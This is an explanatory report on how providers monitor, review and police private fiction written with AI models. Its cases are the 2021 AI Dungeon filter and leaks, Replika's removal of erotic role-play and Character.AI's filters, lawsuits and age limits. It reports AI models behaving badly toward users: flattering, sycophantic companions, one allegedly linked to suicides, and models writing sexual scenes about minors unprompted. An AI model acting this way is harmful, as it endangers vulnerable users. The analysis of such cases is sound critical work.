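# Safety Monitoring of Private Fiction Written with AI Models

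## How private sessions with AI models are stored, scanned and read

People use AI language models to write fiction, including text adventures that the model narrates, role-play with invented characters, erotica and novels. Many never publish the result. The companies that run the models can still scan the text with software, have staff read it, close the writer's account over it and, in some cases, report the writer to the police. These practices are called safety monitoring. Companies defend them as protection against real violence and exploitation. Critics object that a company should not police what a person imagines in private.

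A private creative session is a story, role-play or other piece of fiction that one user writes with a model and does not publish. AI Dungeon is a text game made by the Utah company Latitude. Its *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* explains that anyone online can open published content, anyone with the link can open unlisted content, and only the player can open private content, which is the default. On a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a story sits in the same history as questions about tax or health. In both cases, "private" describes what other users can open, not what is accessible to the provider, meaning the company that runs the model or the app.

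### Why the provider can read the text

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, runs them unencrypted through a very long series of mathematical operations and turns the result back into words. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that this computation requires full access to the model's inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI services require. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) likewise found that existing privacy techniques either lower the quality of the replies or run several orders of magnitude slower.

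Encrypting stored stories protects them less than a user may suppose. Latitude encrypts AI Dungeon players' stories but keeps the keys on its own server, and decrypts a story whenever the player opens it or the model needs it. Latitude defends this choice in AI Dungeon's help pages, saying that thousands of people who forgot a password would have lost their stories for good if the keys had stayed on players' devices. NovelAI, a subscription storytelling service, encrypts each story in the user's browser before storage, so a user who resets a forgotten password loses the stories on the server, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. NovelAI's servers still receive unencrypted parts of the story with each request, though the company says it neither stores nor logs them.

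NovelAI's design leaves much less for a thief or a court to find. But both companies hold readable text while generating a response, and only their policies keep them from retaining it. Latitude tells players on AI Dungeon's visibility page that "even Latitude staff cannot see" private stories. Since Latitude holds the keys, "do not" would be safer wording than "cannot". Another AI Dungeon help page comes closer to this, saying that staff read player inputs only with permission, for support or when a player submits feedback.

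Special hardware offers partial protection. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The chip issues a signed proof of which program is running inside, and the user's device checks this proof before sending text that only the sealed area can decrypt. The chatbot Confer, from the founder of the messenger Signal, uses this method, according to heise online's news article *Confer*. Such services remain the exception, and sealed hardware does not by itself rule out monitoring, because a scanning program can also run inside the sealed area. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages on the user's device, paired with fully automated safety detection and a small team of human reviewers for the most serious cases.

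### From a flag to a ban or a police report

Suppose a ChatGPT user is drafting a thriller narrated by a man who plans to shoot his former colleagues. Over several weeks, the user asks for the man's diary entries, scenes of his quarrels and an account of the morning of the attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, sets out the steps that could follow. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional and historical contexts as well as dangerous ones, and says it trains the model to tell them apart.

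The first restriction comes from the model itself, which may write the scene but leave out detailed instructions that would work in real life. Such a restriction is an output limit if it involves no flag, penalty or human review.

Separately, automated systems analyse the text and the user's behaviour. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching finds copies, so it is of little use for detecting a newly written story. One of the other tools would have to detect the thriller and flag the conversation or the account.

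Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says this is because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A fictional murderer's diary, for example, needs such context, and a reviewer who scrolls back will probably see chapter headings and requests for better dialogue. But the review that protects the writer from a mistaken ban also intrudes on their privacy, because a stranger reads the manuscript. Much of the later disagreement is about this trade-off.

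The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for closer review. If a breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal the decision to OpenAI. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured risk criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, a threshold it describes as flexible, it makes a referral, meaning that it notifies the police on its own initiative. If a teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may also message the parents.

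OpenAI's account contains no figures, such as the number of flags, reviews, bans or referrals, or the share of appeals that succeed. It also does not cover whether users ever learn that somebody read their conversation if the reviewers dismissed the flag.

Other providers stop much earlier in the sequence. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes how AI Dungeon generates several candidate replies, discards those that fail a filter and delivers one that passes. If none passes, the player sees a message and suggestions for continuing the story. Private play leads to no flags, suspensions or bans, and no human reviews the cases in which the filter acts.

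### Who else sees a session

People other than safety reviewers also read private sessions. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies to help improve them. The contractors can read sessions that were never flagged. They see no usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI did not answer before Cox's article appeared when asked where it tells users about human readers, but afterwards pointed to a help page. Anthropic told Cox that it also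 uses human review, and Constantin reports that it does so only for users who opt in.

Advertising and analytics companies also receive data. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots in April 2026, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and SeaArt. On each site they opened a new account in Chrome, typed the same sensitive prompt, "pregnancy test near me", and recorded the network traffic until the reply was complete. They then searched the traffic for content, such as the prompt, the reply and the chat's web address, and for identifying information, such as the account holder's name and email. They also searched for encoded, compressed and hashed versions of this information.

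Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier, which identifies a particular chat without disclosing its text, but can lead to the text if the link opens without a login. Three sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen so the site's owner can replay the visit. On SeaArt, that text included several sentences of role-play. All three also sent Clarity the user's name and email. Their privacy policies name some recipients of data but omit Clarity.

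Private modes made a large difference. Seven of the services offered one, and the researchers saw no content or identity reach any third party in those sessions. Character.AI, PolyBuzz and SeaArt, where role-play is a large part of the appeal, did not offer one. The study used one short prompt per site and left out mobile apps, so it tests how the websites work but cannot show how much fiction reaches third parties through them.

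Many story apps also use a model supplied by another company. Simonite (2021) recounts in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that AI Dungeon was developed using OpenAI's technology. A player's text may then pass through two companies, each with its own rules, and the player may know of only one of them. The supplier can also keep a copy. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI normally kept the outputs it served to business customers for 30 days.

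That practice changed in May 2025, when a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve those outputs and even users' temporary chats. The newspaper then sought a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI fought the demand, saying the newspaper's outside lawyers and technical consultants would be able to read the conversations once it had removed identifying details. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, responded that a company serious about privacy would not collect so much. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, says OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, reportedly with so many redactions that the court called it unusable,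 so it is unclear how much the lawyers could read.

### Three things called "abuse"

Providers justify monitoring as a defence against abuse, a word that covers three different problems. One is forbidden fiction, meaning invented text that the provider bans regardless of the writer's intent. The main example is sexual content about fictional minors. This is distinct from child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in US federal law means images and video rather than text. AI Dungeon's filter targets forbidden fiction that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

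Abuse can also mean real harm that the user is planning or committing, in which case the story matters only as evidence of that harm. If the thriller writer has no colleagues in mind, there is no real harm to find, however violent the chapter. OpenAI's procedure for violence mostly deals with this kind of abuse.

The bot can also harm the user. Cox mentions lawsuits alleging that an excessively flattering OpenAI model, 4o, contributed to several suicides. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its model's safety performance can degrade over longer interactions, which is a particular worry for role-play that runs for months. In these cases, monitoring should check the model's replies, and banning the user would punish the possible victim.

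An argument that works for one of these problems often fails for another. The need to tell police about a planned shooting doesn't justify reading erotica, and a filter that stops a model from writing a banned scene doesn't identify dangerous users.

### Tests of legitimacy

Two published standards offer a way to judge these practices. The *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), known as the Necessary and Proportionate principles, came out of a worldwide consultation with civil society groups, industry, and legal and technical experts. More than 400 organisations have signed them, according to *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019), a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Their stated scope is the obligations of states. The Santa Clara Principles address companies, but chiefly those that moderate what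 users post on platforms. Civil society groups launched them in 2018 and issued a second edition in December 2021, as New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021) records. Twelve large companies endorsed the original version, but the coalition concedes in its *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* that very few have fully met it. Neither document deals with unpublished fiction written with a model, so applying them here takes some judgement. The 2013 requirement of approval by a judicial authority has no direct counterpart, because a provider has no judge to ask before it opens a session, but six tests do carry over.

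Under the Santa Clara Principles, users should be able to find out in advance what a company forbids, when it suspends accounts and how much it relies on automation. After a penalty, the company should tell the user which content broke which rule and how it was detected, and disclose any state involvement unless the law forbids it. The 2013 principles allow a delay if notice would seriously jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance or if life is in imminent danger.

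Necessity means that monitoring must be the only way to reach a legitimate aim, or the least intrusive of several ways. Whoever monitors must prove this. If an output limit already prevents the harm, human review needs further justification.

Assessing proportionality means weighing the expected benefit against the harm to the person, considering how sensitive the information is and how severe the intrusion is. Sexual fantasy is among the most sensitive kinds of text. The consequences of a flag range from a blocked sentence to a police visit, and a flag that justifies blocking a sentence may fall far short of justifying a call to the police.

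The Santa Clara Principles permit companies to use automated detection only where they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality, and call on them to publish success rates and the outcomes of appeals. An inaccurate monitor can flag innocent stories (false positives) or miss what it is supposed to find.

Under the 2013 principles, authorities may access only relevant information, only authorised officials may see it, and they may use it only for the purpose for which they received it. They must promptly destroy or return any excess. If a provider followed the same rules, a reviewer who opened a session to look for a threat could not pass the rest of it to a team that trains models.

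Remedy is the chance to have a mistake corrected. The Santa Clara Principles call for an appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision, a chance to submit further information, and an answer that gives reasons. A novelist could use that chance to send the book's outline. But users can appeal only a penalty they know about. If a reviewer reads a session and dismisses it, the user has no ban to contest and won't know the session was read unless the provider tells them.

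## The AI Dungeon filter of 2021

In the last week of April 2021, Latitude began filtering AI Dungeon for sexual content about minors and told players that its staff would read private stories the filter flagged. Players protested within days. Latitude had stopped reading the flagged stories by the end of August, and has since apologised for most of what it did during those months.

### A game that ran on OpenAI's model

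Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder and chief executive, launched AI Dungeon in late 2019. The player types an action, the model continues the story, and this repeats for as long as the player likes. Utah Business, a regional magazine, reported 100,000 players in the first week and more than a million after six weeks. Walton told Publishers Weekly (2020) that the game had served more than 18.5 million adventures by August 2020. Screen Rant noted that app stores rated it 17+. A safe mode kept the text mild until the player switched it off.

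Latitude first generated the game's text with OpenAI's GPT-2, which anyone could download and run. In mid-2020 it moved to the much stronger GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and rented out. The stories improved, but Latitude gave up a good deal of control because players' turns now passed through OpenAI's computers under OpenAI's rules. The game also could not have continued if OpenAI had withdrawn. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account of the affair, describes OpenAI as the company's exclusive provider of language models at the time.

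As late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that Latitude did not intend to police players' stories, and that it wanted to help people avoid content they did not want to see.

### Who found the stories

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the trouble began. Wired reported at the time that a new OpenAI monitoring system had caught some players typing words that led the game to write sexual encounters involving children, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* gives the same account. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, also recalls in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of a New York Times essay, that the team discovered the problem. He says that sometimes the user started such scenes and sometimes the AI did.

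Latitude says it was the one that raised the issue with OpenAI, after noticing in early 2021 that players were *publishing* stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children.

Whether the filter was prompted by published stories or by OpenAI's monitoring matters for privacy. Taking down a published story invades nobody's privacy, and Latitude could have moderated the page where players shared their stories. A system that scans what players type covers both private and published play, so a problem found that way leads naturally to a filter on both. Both explanations may be partly true, since Utah Business saw plenty of pornographic stories on the sharing page, including some of "a more niche taste". But OpenAI's monitoring seems the likelier trigger. Adler and the press reports agree on it, although the reports may all go back to Wired. Latitude wrote its version later, after it had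 changed suppliers and while it was trying to win players back, and it did not explain why a problem with published stories required reading unpublished ones.

It is also unclear whether the players had broken an existing rule. Utah Business reported that OpenAI complained of content that violated its terms of service, but Latitude recalls that OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit the content. In its own announcement that April, Latitude treated the stories as already forbidden on AI Dungeon.

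Neither company thought the ban itself was a hard decision. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired. Latitude agreed with the rule and still has it. After months of internal debate, OpenAI went further and prohibited all erotic uses of its models. According to Adler's essay, it did so because users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and because OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotica safely. Altman's remark addresses only what the model should write, though, and the revolt was mostly about who should read players' drafts and who should lose an account.

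Latitude says OpenAI let it choose between building a filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked sex and fantasy violence, both common in adventure games. "The risk of getting shut down was real," Latitude writes. The company, which had about 20 employees, built its own filter.

### The unannounced test

Latitude switched on a test version of the filter on 26 April without telling anyone. In the middle of some sexual scenes, players began to get the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", with no explanation. According to Utah Business, players worked out by trial and error that scenes with minors or bestiality triggered it. Latitude explained the filter in a blog post a day later. It described the target as child sexual abuse material, although this was text, and defined that broadly to include "suggestive" content about minors, fantasy content such as "loli" (sexualised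 childlike characters, a genre from Japanese comics) and characters who only appear to be minors.

In the same post, quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, Latitude admitted that it had not given the community advance notice and that even the platform's moderators were caught off guard.

The filter also flagged harmless text. TechSpot reports that it flagged the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", where "turn on" may have been matched as sexual content. It also flagged another player's line about a "British boy" in a green jacket. One player told Vice that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. The same player had written a story as a mother, and the filter would not let the AI mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work.

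One would expect mistakes like these from a program that matches words. According to *AuroraPurgatio*, a dossier on the game by the pseudonymous critic Aurora, Latitude had used regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings of characters. A pattern can find "8-year-old" near a word on a list, but it cannot detect that the eight-year-old is a computer. Players also posted scenes that the filter should have stopped but didn't. Latitude later called the filter "poorly executed" and admitted that false positives made it hard even for players who understood the rule to write stories. The filter clearly fails the Santa Clara test of accuracy.

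Had the filter only blocked sentences, it would have been an irritating output limit. Latitude attached readers and penalties to it.

### Staff as readers

Latitude said in its blog post that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. On Discord, the chat service where many players gathered, the company said that a moderator would stop reading if a flag looked wrong. If the flag looked right, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use.

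Walton told Vice that a Latitude developer did the checking, and that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules. The second claim cannot be quite right, because a moderator has to read a flagged story to find out whether it breaks the rules. Every false flag that reached a moderator therefore also took some privacy from an innocent player.

The search of other stories is harder to justify. Reading the rest of a flagged story before banning a player is defensible, because a single ambiguous sentence is weak evidence and the context may show that the player did nothing wrong. But Latitude described searching a player's separate private stories for further offences, after a flag from a word-matching filter that it was still testing. This policy ignored the limits on access and use in the 2013 surveillance principles, because it let Latitude read all of a player's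 stories after one passage was flagged, and use what it read both to punish the player and to improve the software. It fell short on proportionality for the same reason, given how intimate much of the material was.

The monitoring upset players. One, who had used the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse, told Vice it was like learning of "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". Others accepted the ban on sexual content about minors but worried that more bans would follow. A player on Discord, quoted by Utah Business, predicted that enforcement of the community guidelines would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time". The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. NovelAI, a project that did not yet have a test version, drew more than 6,000 people to its Discord server in a few days by promising to run on an open-source model outside OpenAI's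 oversight.

### What 188,000 adventures contained

In the same week, a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps published the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021). The report began as ordinary security work unconnected to the filter. AI Dungeon's upvote function took a story's number and could return the whole story, private or not. Latitude numbered stories in sequence, so anyone could request them in order from 1, at about a thousand requests a minute. AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw once before and found it open again on 18 April. The researcher downloaded every adventure created from 15 to 18 April, told Latitude on the 19th, counted what was in the stories and deleted them.

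The download held 343,000 adventures and 12 million actions, or single turns. AetherDevSecOps discarded multiplayer games, text written by the model, opening prompts, copied adventures and anything beyond a user's fifth adventure. This left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million turns typed by players. AetherDevSecOps labelled an adventure explicit if a player had typed a word that is only used sexually, and only "not safe for work" if the word also has non-sexual uses. By this method, 46.3% of the adventures were not safe for work, including the 31.4% that were explicit.

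AetherDevSecOps called both percentages lower bounds because the word lists were not exhaustive. The lists would miss sex scenes written in euphemisms, for example. But the method can also overcount, because one word was enough to label an adventure. The average adventure in the sample had about 21 player turns, so a long quest with a single crude joke could count the same as a story that was erotic throughout. The 46.3% is the less reliable figure, since it depends on words with innocent uses. Nobody can check the labels against the stories, which are now gone. The four days ran from a Thursday to a Sunday and may not be typical of the week.

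The figures count adventures, up to five from one person, rather than users, but AetherDevSecOps went on to write of "almost half of the userbase". Four years later, Adler's essay cited an analysis in which more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". This is probably the same 31.4% figure, cited without its caveats.

AetherDevSecOps did not count sexual content about minors, the one thing Latitude's filter was meant to detect, so the analysis cannot show whether OpenAI had found a handful of players writing it or thousands. The analysis is good evidence of how much sexual writing of every kind the filter had to sort through, and of how much harm a breach of the archive could do. The researcher compared such a breach to the hacking of an adult website, with the same opportunities for blackmail.

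The volume also makes "very few cases" hard to believe. Players started 343,000 adventures in four days, or about 86,000 a day. If the filter had wrongly flagged one in a hundred, Latitude's 20 employees would have had about 860 innocent stories to open every day.

Latitude fixed the vulnerability promptly. The company says in *2021 API Vulnerability* that, as far as it knows, only the researcher used it, and admits that it took too long to tell players. Most players learned of it from AetherDevSecOps.

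### The Taskup leak

A month later, on 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the anonymous message board 4chan. This leak had a different cause from the April one, though people often confuse the two. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* describes the cause.

OpenAI was working on ways to identify sexual text about children. This required examples that people had read and labelled, so OpenAI sent samples to an outside labelling firm. The samples included AI Dungeon stories, which Latitude says OpenAI shared without its knowledge or permission. The labelling firm used another company, Taskup, and a single Taskup contractor posted parts of the stories on 4chan. The contractor also claimed to have information that would identify a player. That information was never made public, but Latitude thinks a player may have typed real names and places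 into an adventure.

The person who leaked these excerpts worked for a subcontractor of one of OpenAI's suppliers, whereas a player who had read Latitude's announcement closely would have expected a Latitude employee to open a flagged story. The April security hole came from carelessness that could occur at any online game. In the Taskup leak, the contractor had the text only because OpenAI wanted to detect forbidden fiction, so the leak should be counted among the harms of such detection. It is also the episode's clearest failure to limit who may see the material.

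Players did not hear about the leak promptly either. Latitude's lawyers advised silence until the company had reported to every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. OpenAI insisted on approving all communications and was slow to do so. The 2013 principles excuse late notice on two grounds, neither of which applied here, and Latitude now calls the delay a mistake. Most of this account comes from Latitude, which reports OpenAI's internal investigation secondhand and places much of the blame on others.

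### Bans for text the model wrote

The first version of the filter could also ban players automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some by mistake. Some of these players lost their accounts over sentences that the model had written.

The model produced explicit content with little prompting. The Utah Business reporter turned safe mode off, played a princess setting out to rescue a kingdom, and soon had a story too graphic for the office. The reporter found that while a player might prompt such scenes, most of the explicit detail came from the AI. To continue a story, the game has to feed earlier parts of it back to the model, so what the model wrote on one turn becomes part of the input on the next. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study claimed that this led to the bans, because players who sent the AI's own text back to it were automatically suspended. The comment is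 weak evidence alone, but it fits what Latitude later conceded.

Players looked for the source of the scenes and found part of it in Latitude's own files. Latitude had fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small collection of text to give them the style of a text adventure. Aurora recovered the collection from the game's public code archive, where Walton had deleted it in December 2019. It came from 93 hand-picked interactive stories and contained fictional minors in sexual and violent situations. To find out whether this material still shaped the game, Aurora fed AI Dungeon the names of characters from the stories, such as Count Grey and an invented race of elves called the svelk. In May 2021 they still appeared in their old roles in the models' output. The svelk made this a good test because a model is unlikely to have learned about them anywhere else.

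Aurora also concluded that the fine-tuning was the main source of the forbidden scenes, but the test cannot establish this. TechSpot reported that Walton noticed sexual situations with children shortly after the move to GPT-3, whereas the 93 stories had been in use since GPT-2. That timing suggests GPT-3 itself was at least partly responsible, although a more capable model might have drawn more from the same stories. Latitude eventually found both causes. It removed the unsafe text and trained a new model, then discovered unsafe data in OpenAI's base model too, and the scenes continued. Latitude acknowledges that some players lost their accounts "for content they didn't write".

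Other users did generate much of the banned material deliberately, as *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) accepts, and TechSpot reported that moderators had banned people for doing so. A player who steers a story in small, bland steps until the model writes a forbidden scene is more responsible for it than one whose story took an unexpected turn, even if the model wrote the explicit words in both cases. *The Ethics of AI in Games* objects that Latitude held users wholly responsible for text that its own algorithm had helped to write. The objection seems fair, because an automatic ban is imposed without anyone checking how the scene came about.

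AI Dungeon's records evidently distinguished players' turns from the AI's, since AetherDevSecOps could strip the model's text out of the downloaded adventures. A reviewer handling an appeal could have started by checking who wrote the flagged text. But when the filter went live, Latitude was still working on a way for users to report false positives, so players were penalized before they had a way to contest it. In its later apology to the banned players, Latitude did not mention restoring their accounts.

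### The August agreement

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI in a statement that Techdirt quotes. Until then, players could not continue if their input triggered OpenAI's filter. Under the new arrangement, Latitude would send such requests to its own models, where only Latitude's narrower content rules applied. Processing was slower whenever the game switched models, but players got fewer false flags and suspensions. Latitude also ended manual moderation that month.

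The agreement is the strongest evidence that what Latitude had done since April was unnecessary. OpenAI did not want its models to write these scenes, and routing the requests to another model prevented that without anyone reading a private story or losing an account. It is less certain that Latitude could have done the same in April, because it needed OpenAI's consent and a good enough substitute model, and it had a deadline. Latitude also maintains that OpenAI's policy required it to moderate stories by hand. If so, OpenAI deserves much of the blame for the reading of private stories. But the deadline does not explain why Latitude didn't announce the test, which it could have done in an afternoon.

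Latitude has since changed its main AI supplier and stopped depending on any single one, which gives it more freedom to set its own terms. According to its *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, it now relies only on an output limit for private single-player stories.

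## Moderation disputes in companion apps

A companion app lets a user hold a continuing conversation with a simulated character, often a friend or partner. The conversation is fiction in much the same sense as an AI Dungeon story, since the character has an invented personality and the two act out scenes together. But it can run for months, and the user appears in it, usually as some version of themselves. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the characters as "highly affirming and sycophantic" and says the bonds users form with them resemble real human connection.

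In a companion app, a blocked reply can feel like rejection by a partner, whereas an AI Dungeon player who runs into a filter can drop the story and start another. The bot itself may also cause harm. A user who writes "I can't go on without you" may be writing dialogue, giving a real warning, or doing some of both.

### Replika and the end of erotic role-play

Replika is a companion chatbot from the US company Luka. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reports that in late 2022 some users complained that even the free version was making unwanted sexual comments. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then urgently ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*). The Garante objected that the app did not check ages and that children could receive replies "absolutely inappropriate to their age".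 It also found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing children's data. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

Luka strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for subscribers worldwide. A companion that had joined in sexual scenes a week earlier now answered "let's change the subject". The order applied only to Italy and concerned children, so it gave Luka much more reason to strengthen age checks than to change what adults elsewhere could write.

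On 24 March Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companion, including erotic role-play. Because the cut-off was based on sign-up date rather than age, an adult who joined in March did not get the feature, while a 16-year-old who had joined in January could regain it unless they failed the new age checks.

In June 2023, after the reversal, the Garante told Luka to improve its privacy policy and age verification, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists the articles of EU data protection law that Luka breached, including those that require companies to have a lawful basis for using data and to tell people how they use it. The Garante also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka had a court challenge pending when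 the Garante announced the fine.

### How Replika users reacted

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and colleagues used the update as a natural experiment. They collected the archived posts from January and February 2023 in every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name. This gave them 12,793 posts by 3,784 users, 3,072 of them from before 3 February and 9,721 from after. Software then labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral and assigned it an emotion.

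Before the update, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they had 141 negative and 60 positive. A busier forum has more posts of every kind, so the share of negative posts matters more than the count. That share rose by about 11 percentage points after the update. It hardly changed around the same date in 2022 and didn't rise after a different Replika update in June 2023.

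The researchers searched the posts for signs of mental distress, such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone". They found 4 such posts before the update (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%). Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, making them about five times as common after the update as posts showing distress, although people in a crisis may be the least likely to post about it. The forums' moderators were worried enough to put up links to suicide prevention hotlines.

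Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to a feeling of having lost the companion altogether.

People who post in a Replika forum are probably more attached to the app than most of its users, and De Freitas and colleagues accept that comparing posts from before and after the update cannot establish cause. They therefore ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Participants who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested averaged 51 on a 100-point scale of mourning. The average was 39 among those who also read that the company would let them go back to the old companion, still far above the 8 among those who read that nothing had changed and had no such option. Participants were guessing how they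 would feel, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the posts of how bad the real update was, but it is better evidence of what causes such a reaction.

According to published accounts, Luka penalised nobody for requesting a sexual scene and only limited the app's output. In AI Dungeon, that would have been the gentle option. The study is good evidence that taking something away from an established companion can hurt users badly even when nobody reads their chats. It gives much less reason to object to a limit set from the start, because Luka's change was sudden and unannounced, and the forum posts don't show whether the harm came from losing the sexual scenes or from the lack of warning.

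### Character.AI's filter and the Setzer suit

Character.AI users write characters, publish them and talk to characters published by others. Many of the characters come from films, games and books. The company filters sexual content for adults as well as teenagers, and users have objected to the filter for much of the service's life. After the company tightened its rules in December 2024 and deleted some user-made characters, users complained that the remaining ones were too restricted and had lost their personality.

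The best account of how the filter works is *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026 by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In October 2025, eSafety required the companies behind four companion apps to describe their safety systems as they stood from July to September. The report summarizes their answers, which eSafety did not test. Character.AI said it checked both what users typed and what the model wrote. If the filter withheld a reply, the user saw a pop-up telling them to follow the rules, even though the model had written the reply.

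Character.AI's policy on bans had a similar flaw. eSafety asked about new child sexual exploitation material, a category that in Australia includes text. The company banned or suspended users when it detected this material in the model's replies, but not when it detected references to it in users' prompts. One practical reason may be that a finished scene is clearer evidence than a request. But the policy exposes users to bans over text the model wrote, as happened at AI Dungeon.

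Parents had the opposite complaint, that Character.AI did too little. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a months-long relationship with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Barron (2025) tells the family's story in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that the service lacked proper safeguards and used addictive design. She also accused Character.AI of sexually and emotionally abusing her son, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. Other families later sued too. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle her suit and related ones on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what the company should have done.

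While the suits were pending, Character.AI gave teenagers a separate model with stricter filters and a notice after an hour of continuous use. Futurism found that characters it had reported to the company stayed online. One of them, "Your Uncle", had "creepy and perverted" in its public description and had been used in more than 80,000 conversations. Privacy doesn't excuse this failure, because the characters were public and the company could have removed them without opening anyone's chat.

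### Age limits and reports to parents

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. An age limit has an advantage over a filter or a reviewer because the company only has to know which users are children and does not have to judge what anyone's story means.

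According to eSafety, none of the four apps had robust age checks in mid-2025. They relied on app store ratings, the age users gave at sign-up, or both. Futurism reports that Character.AI's replacement for these methods includes an in-house tool that analyses users' chats and connected accounts. So software has to examine adults' private role-play to exclude children. Such a tool could plausibly misclassify an adult who plays a schoolchild in a story as a child. Automated analysis is less intrusive than human review, and the software needs to produce only an age estimate, but enforcing an age limit this way is still a form of monitoring.

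Character.AI had tried a different approach in March 2025. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a weekly report that shows parents how long their child spends on the service each day, which characters the child talks to most, and for how long. The report does not include the conversations. The teenager has to invite the parent, according to a September 2026 capture of the company's safety page by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

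Giving parents a usage report without the chats respects teenagers' privacy better than showing them the chats would. A parent who sees many hours with one character has a reason to ask about it, and a teenager who is exploring sexuality or complaining about the family does not have to share the transcript. But the report would not have shown Sewell Setzer's mother what her son and the character discussed, and a teenager who is hiding something can choose not to invite a parent. The report has also covered less since November 2025, when the company ended open-ended chats, its main subject, for users it knows to be under 18.

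### The sale of the chats

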